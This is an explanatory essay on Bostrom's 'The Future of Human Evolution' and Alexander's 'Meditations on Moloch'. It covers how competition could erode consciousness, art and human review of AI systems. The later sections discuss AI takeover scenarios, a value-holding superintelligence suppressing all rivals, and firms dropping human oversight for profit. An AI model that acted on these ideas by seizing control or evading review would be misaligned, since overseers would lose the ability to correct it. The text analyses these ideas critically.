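# Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution", Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch", and the argument that competition favors autonomous AI

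## Bostrom's 2004 argument: competition could eliminate what humans value

According to the competition argument, economic and military rivalry will favor artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act on their own over systems that defer to people. A company or army that waits for human approval falls behind one that does not, so autonomous systems could spread even if hardly anyone wanted them to.

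The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) that competition could eliminate consciousness, love, play and art from intelligent life in the far future. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, extended the argument in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) to any contest in which rivals gain by giving up something they all value. Writers on AI later drew on both.

The argument depends on selection, the process by which variants that spread faster make up a growing share of a population. Selection requires that members of the population differ, that they pass on their differences, and that some differences help them spread. Genes, software, and firms that imitate a profitable rival all meet these conditions. The fitness function is the rule that determines which variants spread. The environment and institutions together set this rule, so a new climate or a new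 tax code can change it.

In Bostrom's paper, an upload is a human mind run as software, which anyone with the file and the hardware can copy at will. A singleton is his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, whatever form that power takes.

Bostrom circulated a draft of *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) in May 2001. He then left it alone for three years, by his own account in a message that Michael Wilson (2004) quoted on the mailing list SL4. Much of the paper's reasoning comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She agrees to be copied if the copy's wages would buy a life worth living, and a lender can advance the price of the hardware. Even if most uploads refuse such offers, the few who accept keep copying themselves until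 the wage for contract lawyers falls to nearly the lowest that any of them will take. By then, a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of the one person willing to work for the least. This process selects for people who value life even when it is hard, and lenders speed it up by seeking them out.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applied this reasoning to space colonization. He assumed that colonists' values vary or can mutate, that colonists are free to act on those values, and that no one has property rights in unclaimed star systems. Given enough time, the colonists at the frontier are those who can sustain the highest average speed, and whatever else colonists once valued no longer matters there.

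### The two scenarios

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, which holds that because evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, has so far produced minds, reason and rising living standards, we can trust it to continue. One of his objections is that the past may have been luck. The record cannot settle this, because observers exist only on planets where things went well. Even if life died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it arose, observers on the remaining planets would still see a long run of success in their past. His other objection, which the rest of the paper develops, is that even if progress up to now was close to inevitable, the trend can reverse while technology and complexity keep rising.

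In Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario, uploads copy themselves, and neuroscience advances until engineers can isolate single mental faculties and connect those of different people. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so the standards spread. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic and buys time on an arithmetic module. It hires a language module to phrase its thoughts. Eventually it hands over its personal decisions to "executive-modules" that scan its goals and manage its assets. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans, and more efficient rivals displace them. Eventually the economy consists of modules and huge assemblies of modules, and it is rich and technically brilliant but has nobody conscious in it. Bostrom objects to this outcome because no one is there to enjoy the wealth. He does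 not object to machines replacing biology, since a conscious mind on silicon matters to him as much as one on neurons.

Two steps in this argument are open to doubt. Mental faculties may not be so easy to separate, and Bostrom grants that bundles of roughly human size could turn out to be the most efficient, though he sees no compelling reason to count on it. It is also unclear whether the assemblies would lack consciousness. Bostrom supports the claim that they would by analogy with corporations and states, which most people think have no experience beyond that of their members. On SL4, Jeff Medina objected that removing experience from a mind gains nothing of value, since blind people have no competitive advantage over sighted people. Wilson answered that subjective experience is associated with poor introspection, and that a design restricted to it would waste computing power. The scenario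 depends on which of them is right, and neither had evidence.

The other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, assumes less. Workers remain conscious, but activities such as humor, friendship, sport and philosophy no longer help anyone compete, so drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output fills their time. Bostrom uses "eudaemonic", from the Greek for flourishing, to describe agents that keep both consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake.

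Both scenarios assume that uploading, or something like it, will be developed. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, later proposed the "Technological Completion Conjecture", which states that unless research effectively stops, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture implies that if uploading is possible and research continues, it will be developed eventually, but not by any particular date.

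### Why present wealth and present play are weak evidence

People today are richer than their ancestors, and they have always danced and told jokes. Bostrom finds little comfort in either fact.

Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population. This has happened for two centuries largely because people have fewer children than they could support. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but very few men do. Human desires evolved in an environment that no longer exists, and Bostrom calls this mismatch an evolutionary disequilibrium. Given enough time, selection would remove the mismatch by favoring people who have more children, perhaps through an instinctive aversion to birth control or through cultures like that of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist group whose women average nine children. If present conditions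 stayed the same, Bostrom (2009) wrote, "Malthus would eventually be vindicated", meaning that population would catch up with output and push incomes back toward subsistence.

That happens slowly in biological populations, but it would happen fast among uploads, because a copy needs no childhood and an upload population could double in days. Expanding into space would not prevent it. Even expansion in every direction at the speed of light increases resources only polynomially, while unchecked copying increases the population exponentially.

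Play and art have a better defense. Biologists explain many seemingly useless displays as signals that are hard to fake. A peacock's tail signals fitness because only a fit peacock can grow and carry it. Future minds might keep music and jokes for the same purpose. Bostrom replies that much display in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads reproduce without partners. He adds that auditors could verify a mind's qualities directly, much as lenders prefer bank statements to Rolex watches. He also points out that plenty of extravagant display has no value in itself, such as the potlatch ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth. The point about auditors seems the hardest to answer, because software is much easier to inspect than an animal.

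### Losing while getting richer

If eudaemonic agents are outcompeted, they may lose their resources and die out. They may also survive, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks toward zero. Bostrom counts this dilution as a disaster too, because the rivals consume space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives.

An example, which is not Bostrom's, shows how dilution works. Suppose eudaemonic agents start with 99 percent of all wealth and grow it by 3 percent a year, since they spend part of their income on living well. Their rivals reinvest nearly everything and grow by 5 percent. The rivals catch up after about 239 years. After 500 years, the eudaemonic agents are over two million times richer than at the start but hold only about 0.7 percent of the total. Their wealth relative to the rivals' shrinks by a factor of 1.03/1.05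 every year, so a large head start delays the rivals for a surprisingly short time. If the competition never ends, any lasting gap in growth rates will eventually make the eudaemonic agents' share negligible.

In this example, nobody takes anything from anyone else, and someone who ends up two million times richer might reasonably not feel defeated. The outcome is a disaster only if it is a serious loss when good lives that could have existed do not, as Bostrom believes. A reader who cares only about existing people and their heirs has reason to worry about extinction, but much less about dilution.

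### Why Bostrom concludes that only a singleton would do

If the default course is bad, Bostrom sees two ways to avoid it. Society can stop non-eudaemonic variants from arising, or it can change the fitness function so that eudaemonic ones thrive.

Bostrom rejects prevention as a main strategy. Error-correcting codes can make copying almost perfectly reliable, but new traits also come from recombining modules, enhancing old capacities, and ordinary growth and learning. To block all of these, a society would have to ban experimentation and stop developing. Prevention is also too late, because some people alive now would happily copy themselves, outsource everything and give up leisure if it helped them spread. He still sees a supporting role for narrow measures, such as a law against building powerful AIs whose goals are hostile to human values.

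The remaining option is to change the fitness function. Banning outsourcing would be crude and expensive, since by assumption outsourcing is often the most efficient way to get things done. Bostrom would instead tax it and subsidize eudaemonic minds, so that the most profitable outsourcing continues and the eudaemonic type still flourishes. He does not want to eliminate the other agents, since some of them, such as property-owning robots without feelings, might add more to total wealth than they take. Hanson had also preferred taxing uploads to forbidding them, arguing that a tax lets total wealth grow and can compensate people whose wages fall.

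Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on the market to preserve play, even though anyone who values it can pay for it. First, property rights may fail. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents could seize wealth or influence legislation, and nobody yet owns the rest of the universe. The economist Bryan Caplan estimated a related risk in his 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Hanson expects biological humans to live off their investments in an upload economy. But fast uploads would live through millennia in one human year, so a 0.5 percent chance of expropriation per upload generation comes to around 40 percent per human year. (Caplan himself expects uploads to be docile, but he thinks the figure follows from Hanson's premises.) Second, values drift. If eudaemonic agents occasionally turn into something else, or have offspring that do, an equal flow in the other direction is needed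 to offset the loss. Third, there is a free-rider problem. A million people may all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each sees that one contribution changes almost nothing and spends the money elsewhere.

Someone therefore has to set policy, and Bostrom argues that no local power can sustain it. In the illustration, a yearly tax of about 1.9 percent on the rivals' wealth, spent on consumption, lowers their growth to 3 percent and holds the shares at 99 to 1. Suppose a neighboring society of the same size and make-up levies no such tax. After 50 years, the untaxed society is less than 2 percent richer, a difference hardly anyone would notice. After 500 years, it is about 150 times richer. Selection now acts on societies instead of agents. Leaders of the taxing society who foresee this outcome could drop the policy early. A singleton has no neighbors, so it can be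 less productive than it might be without falling behind a competitor.

The arithmetic does not quite establish Bostrom's conclusion by itself, because the taxing society could keep growing at 3 percent indefinitely behind secure borders. His argument also requires either that those borders fail against a vastly richer neighbor or that the society's falling share counts as the loss. His singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. Alexander's "Gardener" is a later, related idea. Bostrom's definition is so broad that almost any arrangement that solved the problem would qualify, which makes the claim that only a singleton could solve it less alarming than it sounds, and less informative. The claim still implies that coordination must cover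 everyone who competes. Hanson (2008) also emphasized coordination, arguing that how our descendants treat the space frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

### How the argument stands up

Bostrom claims only that nobody has strong reason to rule out either scenario, not that either is the default. He also describes how eudaemonic agents might survive an open war for resources. Advanced minds may be able to commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance, which no animal can do, and some eudaemonic agents could permanently secure their safety by negotiating good terms with the side that goes on to win. He regards this as a wasteful way to reach the same outcome, because the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton. But he warns that a singleton could become a permanent, global, oppressive regime, so its usefulness against one danger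 does not settle whether anyone should promote it now. The revised version of the paper on his website, which cites work as late as 2009, still concludes that controlling evolution requires a singleton, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* took up the same scenarios.

Carl Shulman, on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), disputed the assumption that good values are a serious competitive disadvantage. He imagined two civilizations that start to colonize space at about the same time. The Locusts care only about expanding. The Eudaimonians want worthwhile lives, but they first expand at nearly full speed and turn to welfare only after reaching the farthest accessible galaxies. Their probes must carry vast amounts of data anyway, and instructions to create good lives later might add a billionth to that. If the extra load slows travel by a trillionth, the Eudaimonians are 0.01 light-years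 behind when the Locusts have traveled ten billion. Collisions and uneven distances between stars would affect the race far more than that. The race also has an end, because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach.

This challenges the argument at its weakest point. Dilution requires a lasting gap in growth rates and a long race, and Shulman gives reasons to think that in space the gap is tiny and the race finite. If the 2-point gap in the earlier illustration shrank to a trillionth a year, the rivals would need over four trillion years to draw level. The Future of Humanity Institute paper *Space races* supports the same conclusion. Selection has an opportunity to act in Hanson's model, where colonists make short hops over very many generations, but not in a model of long-range colonization with few generations.

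But the Eudaimonians do well by behaving like Locusts until the race is over. A commenter on Shulman's post observed that this takes foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that engineers can program patience into a probe, which may be true. Another commenter asked whether settlers could defend their claims without using up the resources meant for welfare. The probes' goals also have to stay intact during the journey. Shulman relies on error-correcting codes for this, which Bostrom accepts for copying but not for minds that learn and change along the way. The larger problem is that Shulman's objection does not transfer well from probes to people. A machine can put off happiness for billions of years without making anyone worse off, but if uploads competing for work postpone everything enjoyable until the competition ends, they are themselves living in Bostrom's All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario.

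Hanson would dispute how bad that life is. He argued in 1994 that falling wealth per copy "would not be a bad thing from their point of view", since the uploads chose to have many poorer copies, as parents choose to have children over living alone with more money. In *The Age of Em* he added that poor uploads need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or grime. Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) explains that a virtual world supplies any luxury for almost nothing, but subsistence wages may leave uploads little or no time to enjoy it. As an odd remedy, employers could give one upload a constant vacation, make a thousand copies of it each morning, work the copies for a day and delete them.

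Caplan replied on Econlib that employers might use pain. Hanson takes the rarity of physical punishment in modern workplaces as a sign that it motivates skilled workers badly. Caplan thinks it is rare because free workers would quit, and he notes that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, worked well under threat of execution. Alexander instead worries that employers will modify uploads until they are "effectively inhuman", with no interest in anything but the task. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that this underrates how useful ordinary minds are. He argued that breaks raise output, wandering thoughts turn up hidden problems, and friendships and office politics help work get done. He added that many of the people we most admire, including Alexander, are workaholics.

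That is a fair point about the people who exist now. It is weaker as a forecast, because competition rewards any change that makes a worker cheaper, and a commenter on Hanson's post noted that a version needing 10 percent less processing power could take over a whole industry. The argument is also circular. If selection fills the world with minds that are content to toil, their contentment is a product of selection, and whether it also makes the outcome good is the question in dispute. Bostrom's comparison is a plague that kills every mammal. The germs have proved fitter, but nobody thinks the world is better for it. Hanson's contented workers, unlike germs, have points of view, so the comparison does not refute him. Part of the disagreement is over what to value. According to a second Econlib (2016) post, Hanson rated a future that reaches the upload era at 5, and at 4.9 if biological humans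 die out a year later. Caplan said that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened.

Even if Hanson is right about all of this, his arguments address only one of Bostrom's scenarios. Hanson's uploads are whole human minds. In his 1994 paper, he writes that the upload era ends, and many of the paper's conclusions may no longer hold, once engineers can substantially modify brains or split off "partials" of minds. Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario begins at that point. In his reply to Alexander, Hanson said he was not offering "any long term assurances".

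## Alexander's 2014 essay: how rivals come to sacrifice shared values

Scott Alexander thought that the process Bostrom feared among future uploads was already happening in lakes, suburbs and legislatures. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), he states it as a general rule. Rivals compete for some X, then find a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and those who refuse die out. Once every remaining competitor has made it, their relative standing is about the same as at the start, but all of them are worse off. The process then repeats until they have nothing left to sacrifice.

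Alexander calls such a situation a multipolar trap. He uses Moloch, a god of child sacrifice borrowed from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, as a name for whatever produces these traps. He does not think a demon is responsible, but explains that picturing the system as a person makes it easier to notice how little it resembles one. A week after the essay appeared, Stuart Armstrong (2014), who worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in *Moloch* that the institute might do research on the idea.

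### Rats, fish farms and second jobs

Alexander imagines the first rats to reach an island full of food. They live well and compose works of art. Each has a dozen children, and within a few generations there are ten thousand rats, which is all the island can feed, so some of each new generation die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. Eventually no rat makes art, any sect that revives it goes extinct, and the island still feeds only ten thousand rats. A sect that limits its litters also disappears, as does one that rations nuts because its scientists have noticed that the supply is running out.

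Alexander also reuses a fish-farm story from an earlier critique of libertarianism. A thousand farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. But a farm that switches its filter off saves $300 and suffers only $1 of damage from its own waste, so it gains $299 a month whatever the others do. Once 400 farms have switched off their filters, those farms earn $600 each, less than when everyone filtered, and the rest earn $300. Even then, no polluter would gain by switching its filter back on. A voluntary pact fails for the same reason, since a farm earns the most by being the only one outside it.

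The two-income trap works similarly. Families bid against each other for houses in good school districts, and a family with two salaries can outbid those with one. Once every family has a second salary, each gets the house it would have had anyway but has less time at home.

Alexander's rule covers both the fish farmers and the rats. An enforceable treaty would rescue the farmers, since every farmer would be better off with a clean lake and knows it. But rats that never cared for art lose nothing when it disappears, so they would have no reason to sign a treaty to protect it.

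The essay lists fourteen cases. In the first ten, which also include sweatshops, arms races and cancer, Alexander considers the competition so intense that anyone who holds on to the value goes under, and the competitors end up at subsistence. In the other four (education, science, government corruption and the US Congress), an outside force, usually social stigma, limits the competition. The competitors stay above subsistence, but none can fix the system alone. A scientist who is alone in adopting stricter statistics will publish fewer striking results than colleagues who don't. Alexander estimates that corporate subsidies cost the United States around $100 billion a year. Hardly anyone defends them on principle, but an official who attacks them may lose donors to a rival who promises to leave them alone.

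Alexander chose these cases because they are traps. They illustrate how a trap works and show that traps occur in very different settings, but they cannot show how often rivals who could gain by sacrificing a shared value actually do so. Measuring that would require a set of contests chosen without regard to how they ended.

Some of the cases also fit the rule badly. A long reply on the blog Nintil objects that it is unclear what value bidders sacrifice in a dollar auction, a game whose rules can lead someone to pay $10 for a one-dollar bill, and that cancer cells do not respond to incentives. The objection about cancer cells matters less, since selection does not require intentions. The reply's evidence on the race to the bottom, in which governments attract business by cutting taxes and rules, is more damaging. The studies it cites found no such race in pollution control, though some found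 one in labor regulation. The case that gave the whole phenomenon its popular name therefore seems to hold for only some kinds of rules.

### The four brakes, and how technology weakens them

Alexander sees traps everywhere, yet much art, leisure and kindness survives. He gives four reasons for this and expects technology to undermine all of them.

The first is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it live in plenty until others arrive and breed. Alexander thinks humanity is enjoying a similar period of plenty, which Hanson had called the "dream time". People can spend time on philosophy because few of them are so close to starvation that doing so would kill them. Minds that can copy themselves would use up the surplus quickly, as Bostrom had argued.

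Physical limits also help, because cruelty becomes unprofitable at some point. A slave owner who withholds food and sleep gets less work. Alexander follows the historian John Moes, who wrote that ancient owners often paid slaves wages and let them buy their freedom, since it is hard to supervise skilled work with a whip. By the same reasoning, plantation slavery in the American South was probably inefficient. The Nintil essay replies that Robert Fogel and, apparently, most other economic historians think it was efficient. If so, physical limits restrained owners less than Alexander supposed, even before newer technology. He expects stimulants, sedatives and tracking devices to weaken these limits further, and robots would not be subject to the limits set by food and sleep because they need neither.

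His example of reproduction holds up better. Quiverfull, a Christian movement that favors very large families, has calculated that it could grow from 2 percent of the population to half in three generations if its couples have eight children each and other couples have two. But Quiverfull also admits that 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults. If the movement did no better, only 1.6 of every eight children would stay, fewer than the two parents they replace, and it would shrink. A movement of uploads would have no such losses, at least at first, because a copy begins with all of the original's beliefs.

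The third brake is that competitors often win by giving people what they want. Alexander illustrates it with an Ethiopian coffee plantation competing with others to survive. It cannot let quality fall too far, or Americans will stop buying, and it cannot treat workers too badly, or they will leave. Each protection lasts only as long as the plantation needs those people. If a pesticide raises yields but poisons customers who do not know about it, the plantation will use it. If a baby boom brings five applicants for every job, wages fall. If someone invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply, the plantation fires everyone and no longer has a commercial reason to treat Ethiopian workers well. As robots take over more kinds of work, more people lose their wages, and with them their importance as customers. Alexander took this further in "Ascended Economy?" (2016), which imagines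 an economy that no longer needs people.

The Nintil essay replies that laboratories and lawsuits would expose the pesticide, that displaced pickers could find other work, and that consumers who cared enough could pay extra for hand-picked coffee. The first reply is reasonable for countries with working courts. The second holds only while people can still do something better or more cheaply than machines, and Alexander expects that to change. The third would leave the pickers dependent on the goodwill of customers who still have incomes.

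A better reply is that people can lose their jobs without losing all influence. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the example of parents who hire a security guard. The guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it, and the children benefit. Carlsmith expects human labor to become hopelessly uncompetitive, but he thinks AI systems could in principle do the work while human values still direct it. What happens to the coffee pickers therefore also depends on who owns the robots and who can tax them. Alexander grants that owners may do well, and that a "spectacular social safety net" would help everyone else. But a safety net has to come from politics, and he worries that as propaganda improves, politicians will be able to win votes without serving voters.

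The remaining brake is coordination, the only one Alexander calls good. It needs an agreement and a way to enforce it. Governments supply both, and so do students who shun classmates who cheat. Its weakness is that the enforcers themselves compete for office, money and status. The internet helps people organize, but it also allows untraceable markets that no government can shut down. No coalition could enforce an agreement against a superintelligence that held more than half of all power.

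### Present competition is mostly mild

Zvi Mowshowitz (2019), in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, argues that most of Alexander's cases turn out better than the essay suggests. Dollar auctions are rare, nearly all cells stay healthy, most employers pay more than the minimum wage, and most countries spend a modest share of their income on defense. Mowshowitz thinks pessimists picture every contest as perfect competition, the textbook market in which many sellers offer an identical product, anyone can enter or leave, and the price falls to the cost of production. A seller in such a market who spends money on anything besides production goes bankrupt. In the sequel, *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz accepts that perfect competition would destroy everything except the thing competed for, but he infers that real competition is imperfect because a great deal else survives.

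He also describes how bad systems correct themselves. An organization or civilization with no spare resources stops raising children, maintaining its infrastructure and defending its norms. The next shock destroys it, and a less depleted one replaces it.

Mowshowitz answers Alexander's list of failures with a list of successes, and neither list is a representative sample. But the successes count against Alexander's claim that the first ten cases involve competition intense enough to eliminate everyone who holds back. Even perfect competition would not be enough to bring people to the rats' fate. It removes sellers' excess profits, but it also lowers prices for buyers, and wages fall to subsistence only if workers become abundant relative to the demand for them. That has not happened so far to workers in rich countries, though it could happen if workers can be copied.

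The Nintil essay attacks a different assumption, that competitors are entirely selfish. It argues that lowering selfishness from 100 percent to 95 would be enough to change the outcome. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who objects. Every citizen hates the rule but obeys for fear of the others. According to the Nintil essay, somebody would complain to their family over dinner, the family would not kill them, and dissent would spread from household to household. Prisoners' dilemmas, too, mostly occur between people who will meet again and so have reason to cooperate.

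This is convincing where people choose what to do, but less so for the rats. Scroungers become more common even if almost every rat is generous, unless the generous ones can punish them or keep them off their land. The Nintil essay suggests both remedies, and both are forms of coordination. It also argues that markets are better than evolution because people look ahead, so a firm can prepare for a future shortage and evolution cannot. That is true, but firms also copy each other's profitable practices, and a harmful one can spread through an industry far faster than a gene spreads through a species.

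Alexander could accept most of this, since he never says that the traps have closed. Near the end of the essay he introduces Elua, a god of art, love and kindness who has somehow survived against much fiercer gods. Mowshowitz considers this the most important part of the essay and asks how Elua keeps winning. Part of the answer may be Alexander's third brake, that treating people well is often a winning strategy while workers, customers and voters are useful and can switch to a rival. If that explains Elua's success so far, it is poor evidence about a time when people are no longer useful. Mowshowitz concedes that holding out will not work against artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he calls a static, technologically advanced future, in which shocks no longer reset the system, a "huge problem".

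### Where Alexander thinks it ends

Alexander sees two possible end points unless people make an extraordinary effort to avoid them. In one, which he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, people build a superintelligence without giving it the right goal, and it converts everything into paperclips or something equally arbitrary. In the other, which he takes from Hanson, uploads compete while copying themselves and editing their own code. An upload that still wants art or love can delete the desire, and it is under pressure to do so once its rivals have. The last thing left to give up is consciousness, as in Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario. Alexander adds that competition would not leave humanity even one galaxy, because it is a blind process that no one can bargain with.

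Alexander calls the paperclip outcome "the ultimate trap", but it differs from the other cases because a paperclip maximizer that controls everything has no rivals left. Competition may explain why its builders were careless, but the harm the maximizer does once it has won comes from its goal.

Nick Land, a philosopher whom Alexander both admires and fears, recommends giving in to selection. Land calls it Gnon, a name derived from "Nature and Nature's God", and argues that societies which defy it, such as by supporting people who cannot support themselves, decline and fall. Alexander replies that obedience may protect a society for a little while, but not permanently. He also denies that success shows merit, since evolution has favored wasps that paralyze caterpillars so that their young can eat them alive. He thinks Land missed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level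 of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A contest that selects for intelligence may therefore produce a winner that cares about nothing worthwhile.

Warg Franklin, a blogger influenced by Land, preferred a "walled garden", a strong traditional state that would keep markets, war, evolution and the spread of ideas under control. Alexander praises the proposal but rejects it because everyone outside the state would go on competing. The state would either lose to them, start competing as they do, or spend more and more on keeping them out. Bostrom argues against local policies in a similar way.

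Alexander has some sympathy for monarchy, since a king who has beaten all his rivals has no incentive to sacrifice anything. Real kings, however, depend on generals and officials who can replace them. Alexander himself worries that a country ruled by one man follows that man's whims, and he cites the emperor Caligula. He thinks central control risks a Stalin, but that every trap remains in place without it.

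### The Gardener

Alexander's solution is a "Gardener", a superintelligence that holds human values and rules the whole universe. He takes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the idea that a machine smarter than its designers could design a still smarter one, and so on, until one was far enough ahead to suppress every rival permanently. It would not depend on generals to stay in power, and it would have no outside competitors.

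Carlsmith (2024), in *When "yang" goes wrong*, identifies the Gardener with Bostrom's singleton and notes that the 2004 paper uses similar rhetoric. But the Gardener is a much narrower proposal. Bostrom's singleton need not be an AI, people might build it gradually, and it could allow competition to continue. Alexander's proposal requires an AI that gets far ahead of all the others. If several were likely to improve themselves at once, he writes, "we would be super-doomed". Unlike Bostrom, he also makes good values part of the definition. A tyrannical AI would therefore not count as a Gardener, and the danger lies in trying to build one that does.

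The need for a Gardener depends on how poorly good values fare in competition, which Carlsmith points out is an empirical question. He also asks how well minds smarter than ours would coordinate. Yudkowsky, whose paperclip scenario Alexander borrows, generally expects sufficiently rational agents to avoid multipolar traps. Avoiding these traps would prevent much waste, but it would preserve art and love only if some of the agents cared about them.

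In the later talk, Carlsmith criticizes Alexander's essay for not adequately separating two problems. In an arms race, every side would prefer smaller arsenals, so all have a reason to make a deal, and he is hopeful that better technology will make such deals easier to keep. The problem is harder when one side doesn't want to stop. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", much like Shulman's, that will burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Even a paperclip maximizer would agree to a truce on waste, because it wants the matter for paperclips, but the locusts would refuse. Alexander's fish farmers illustrate the first problem and his artless rats the second, so coordination among everyone, his one good brake, cannot solve every case.

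If Shulman is right that patient settlers can imitate locusts until the race is over, the handicap may be tiny. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the name "strategy-stealing assumption" to the general idea that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. Carlsmith suspects that this assumption fails in important ways. Good agents may refuse to lie or to cause suffering, they may have fragile human bodies to protect, and they may spend effort on keeping their values stable while their rivals let theirs drift. He is also less sure than Alexander that unlimited competition would leave nothing of value. If any mind able to model itself is conscious, even a world of locusts would contain experience. Competitiveness also has no single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land.

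He still concludes that the best futures probably require firm limits on competition, and he finds those limits frightening. Someone would have to stop certain kinds of minds from coming into existence or growing powerful, perhaps by restricting reproduction, research or settlement in space. The same powers could produce totalitarian rule or a stagnant world where nobody can try anything new. In the 2024 essay, Carlsmith also notes that people fear a misaligned AI partly because it would seize control of everything for its own ends, yet Alexander openly wants something that shares human values to do the same. Alexander's defense has to be that what matters is the values of whatever takes control. In that case it is very important to get those values right the first time, because a ruler that can permanently suppress every rival can also prevent anyone from correcting it.

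## What later writers on AI took from the two texts

Neither Bostrom nor Alexander argues that competition selects against deference to humans. Bostrom's uploads, which nobody supervises, give up leisure and then consciousness. Alexander's rivals give up art, clean water or time at home. Later writers reached the competition argument by making human review the value that rivals sacrifice. In human review, a person checks what an AI system is about to do and can correct or stop it. A company that drops review saves time and wages, its rivals copy it, and eventually no company reviews what its AI systems do.

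Review is an odd substitute for art. People value art for itself, so they lose something as soon as it disappears. They value review because it catches errors and bad intentions, so a company that drops it may lose nothing for years. This makes review easier to give up, but it also means that losing review does serious harm only if some systems would do serious harm unchecked, which is a separate claim.

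Even without that claim, the AI version adds four premises:

- Deference costs performance. A system that waits for a person has to be noticeably slower, more expensive or less capable than one that doesn't.
- Designs differ, and companies copy the ones that do well.
- Buyers do not pay enough extra for deference to cover what it costs.
- Nobody enforces a common rule that requires it.

If any of these is false, rivalry need not push review out.

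### Two companies and a penalty

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, two companies sell the same AI service, and each decides whether to keep human review. The table shows one company's profit for each combination of choices.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps review | 10 | 6 |
| Company drops review | 12 | 8 |

Dropping review raises the company's profit from 10 to 12 if the rival keeps it, and from 6 to 8 if the rival has dropped it too. The company gains 2 either way, so dropping review is always better. The rival reasons the same way, and both end up with 8 when they could have had 10. But because the gain is only 2, any larger penalty reverses the choice. With a penalty of 3, a company that drops review makes 9 instead of 10 if its rival keeps review, and 5 instead of 6 if its rival doesn't. Regulators could impose the penalty as a fine,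 or customers could by leaving. The choice depends on the penalty a company expects, so if only one violation in four is detected, the fine has to exceed 8.

A penalty works less well if only one of the companies faces it. Suppose the rival operates in a country without the rule and drops review. The company at home still does better by keeping review, but it earns 6 while the rival earns 12. If both reinvest their profits, unreviewed AI takes over most of the market even though the company at home keeps review. Bostrom argues against purely local taxes on outsourcing for the same reason.

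In the table, the companies suffer once both have dropped review, perhaps because accidents put customers off the whole industry, so they have a reason to ask for a common rule. If both earned 11 instead of 8, anyone harmed would be an outsider, and the companies would prefer a world without review and have a reason to lobby against such a rule.

### From uploads to companies without people

Bostrom reused the 2004 scenarios in *Superintelligence* (2014). In its chapter on multipolar scenarios, in which many powerful agents compete and none controls the rest, he calls the world of the Mindless Outsourcers a "Disneyland without children". He also considers what happens to ordinary people. Like horses after the car arrived, they can no longer earn their keep, though those who own capital may become very rich. His remedy changes too, and much of the book is about how to control the first superintelligence.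 Alexander's essay draws on the book, which is probably how he learned of the 2004 ideas.

Armstrong, responding directly to Alexander, described a more benign version of the Mindless Outsourcers. Engineers might copy useful parts of a human mind without harming anyone and connect them into workers that feel nothing, while people and whole uploads would own the capital. He thought a little coordination could turn some of the nightmare scenarios into outcomes like this one.

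In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander next applies the argument to companies instead of uploads. He imagines a battery maker that employs an inventor who wants to improve the world, workers with families to support and a chief executive who wants a yacht. At the end of the chain, a suburban mother buys a car. Then the company replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software. Each change is profitable. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. The economy keeps growing, but selection among companies has removed its connection to anything people want.

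Alexander has doubts about this story. Companies arise to sell to people, or to other companies that do, so he thinks a closed loop could form only by accident, with one company making steel only for mining robots and another making the robots only to mine steel. People also remain the shareholders of last resort. He worries more about drift, since each company may serve the next one slightly wrongly. For example (the numbers are not his), if each company in a chain of a hundred preserved 99 percent of what the final customer wanted, only about 37 percent would survive. He hopes that governments or charities will give every citizen some shares, but he expects this to help only for a while, because software companies that span borders would be very hard to regulate and would find loopholes in whatever rules their programmers gave them. He does not expect an ascended economy to arise, because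 he thinks a superintelligence would emerge from a laboratory first.

He credits Nick Land as an inspiration and starts from his own review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*. He does not mention Moloch.

### A process that no one in particular runs

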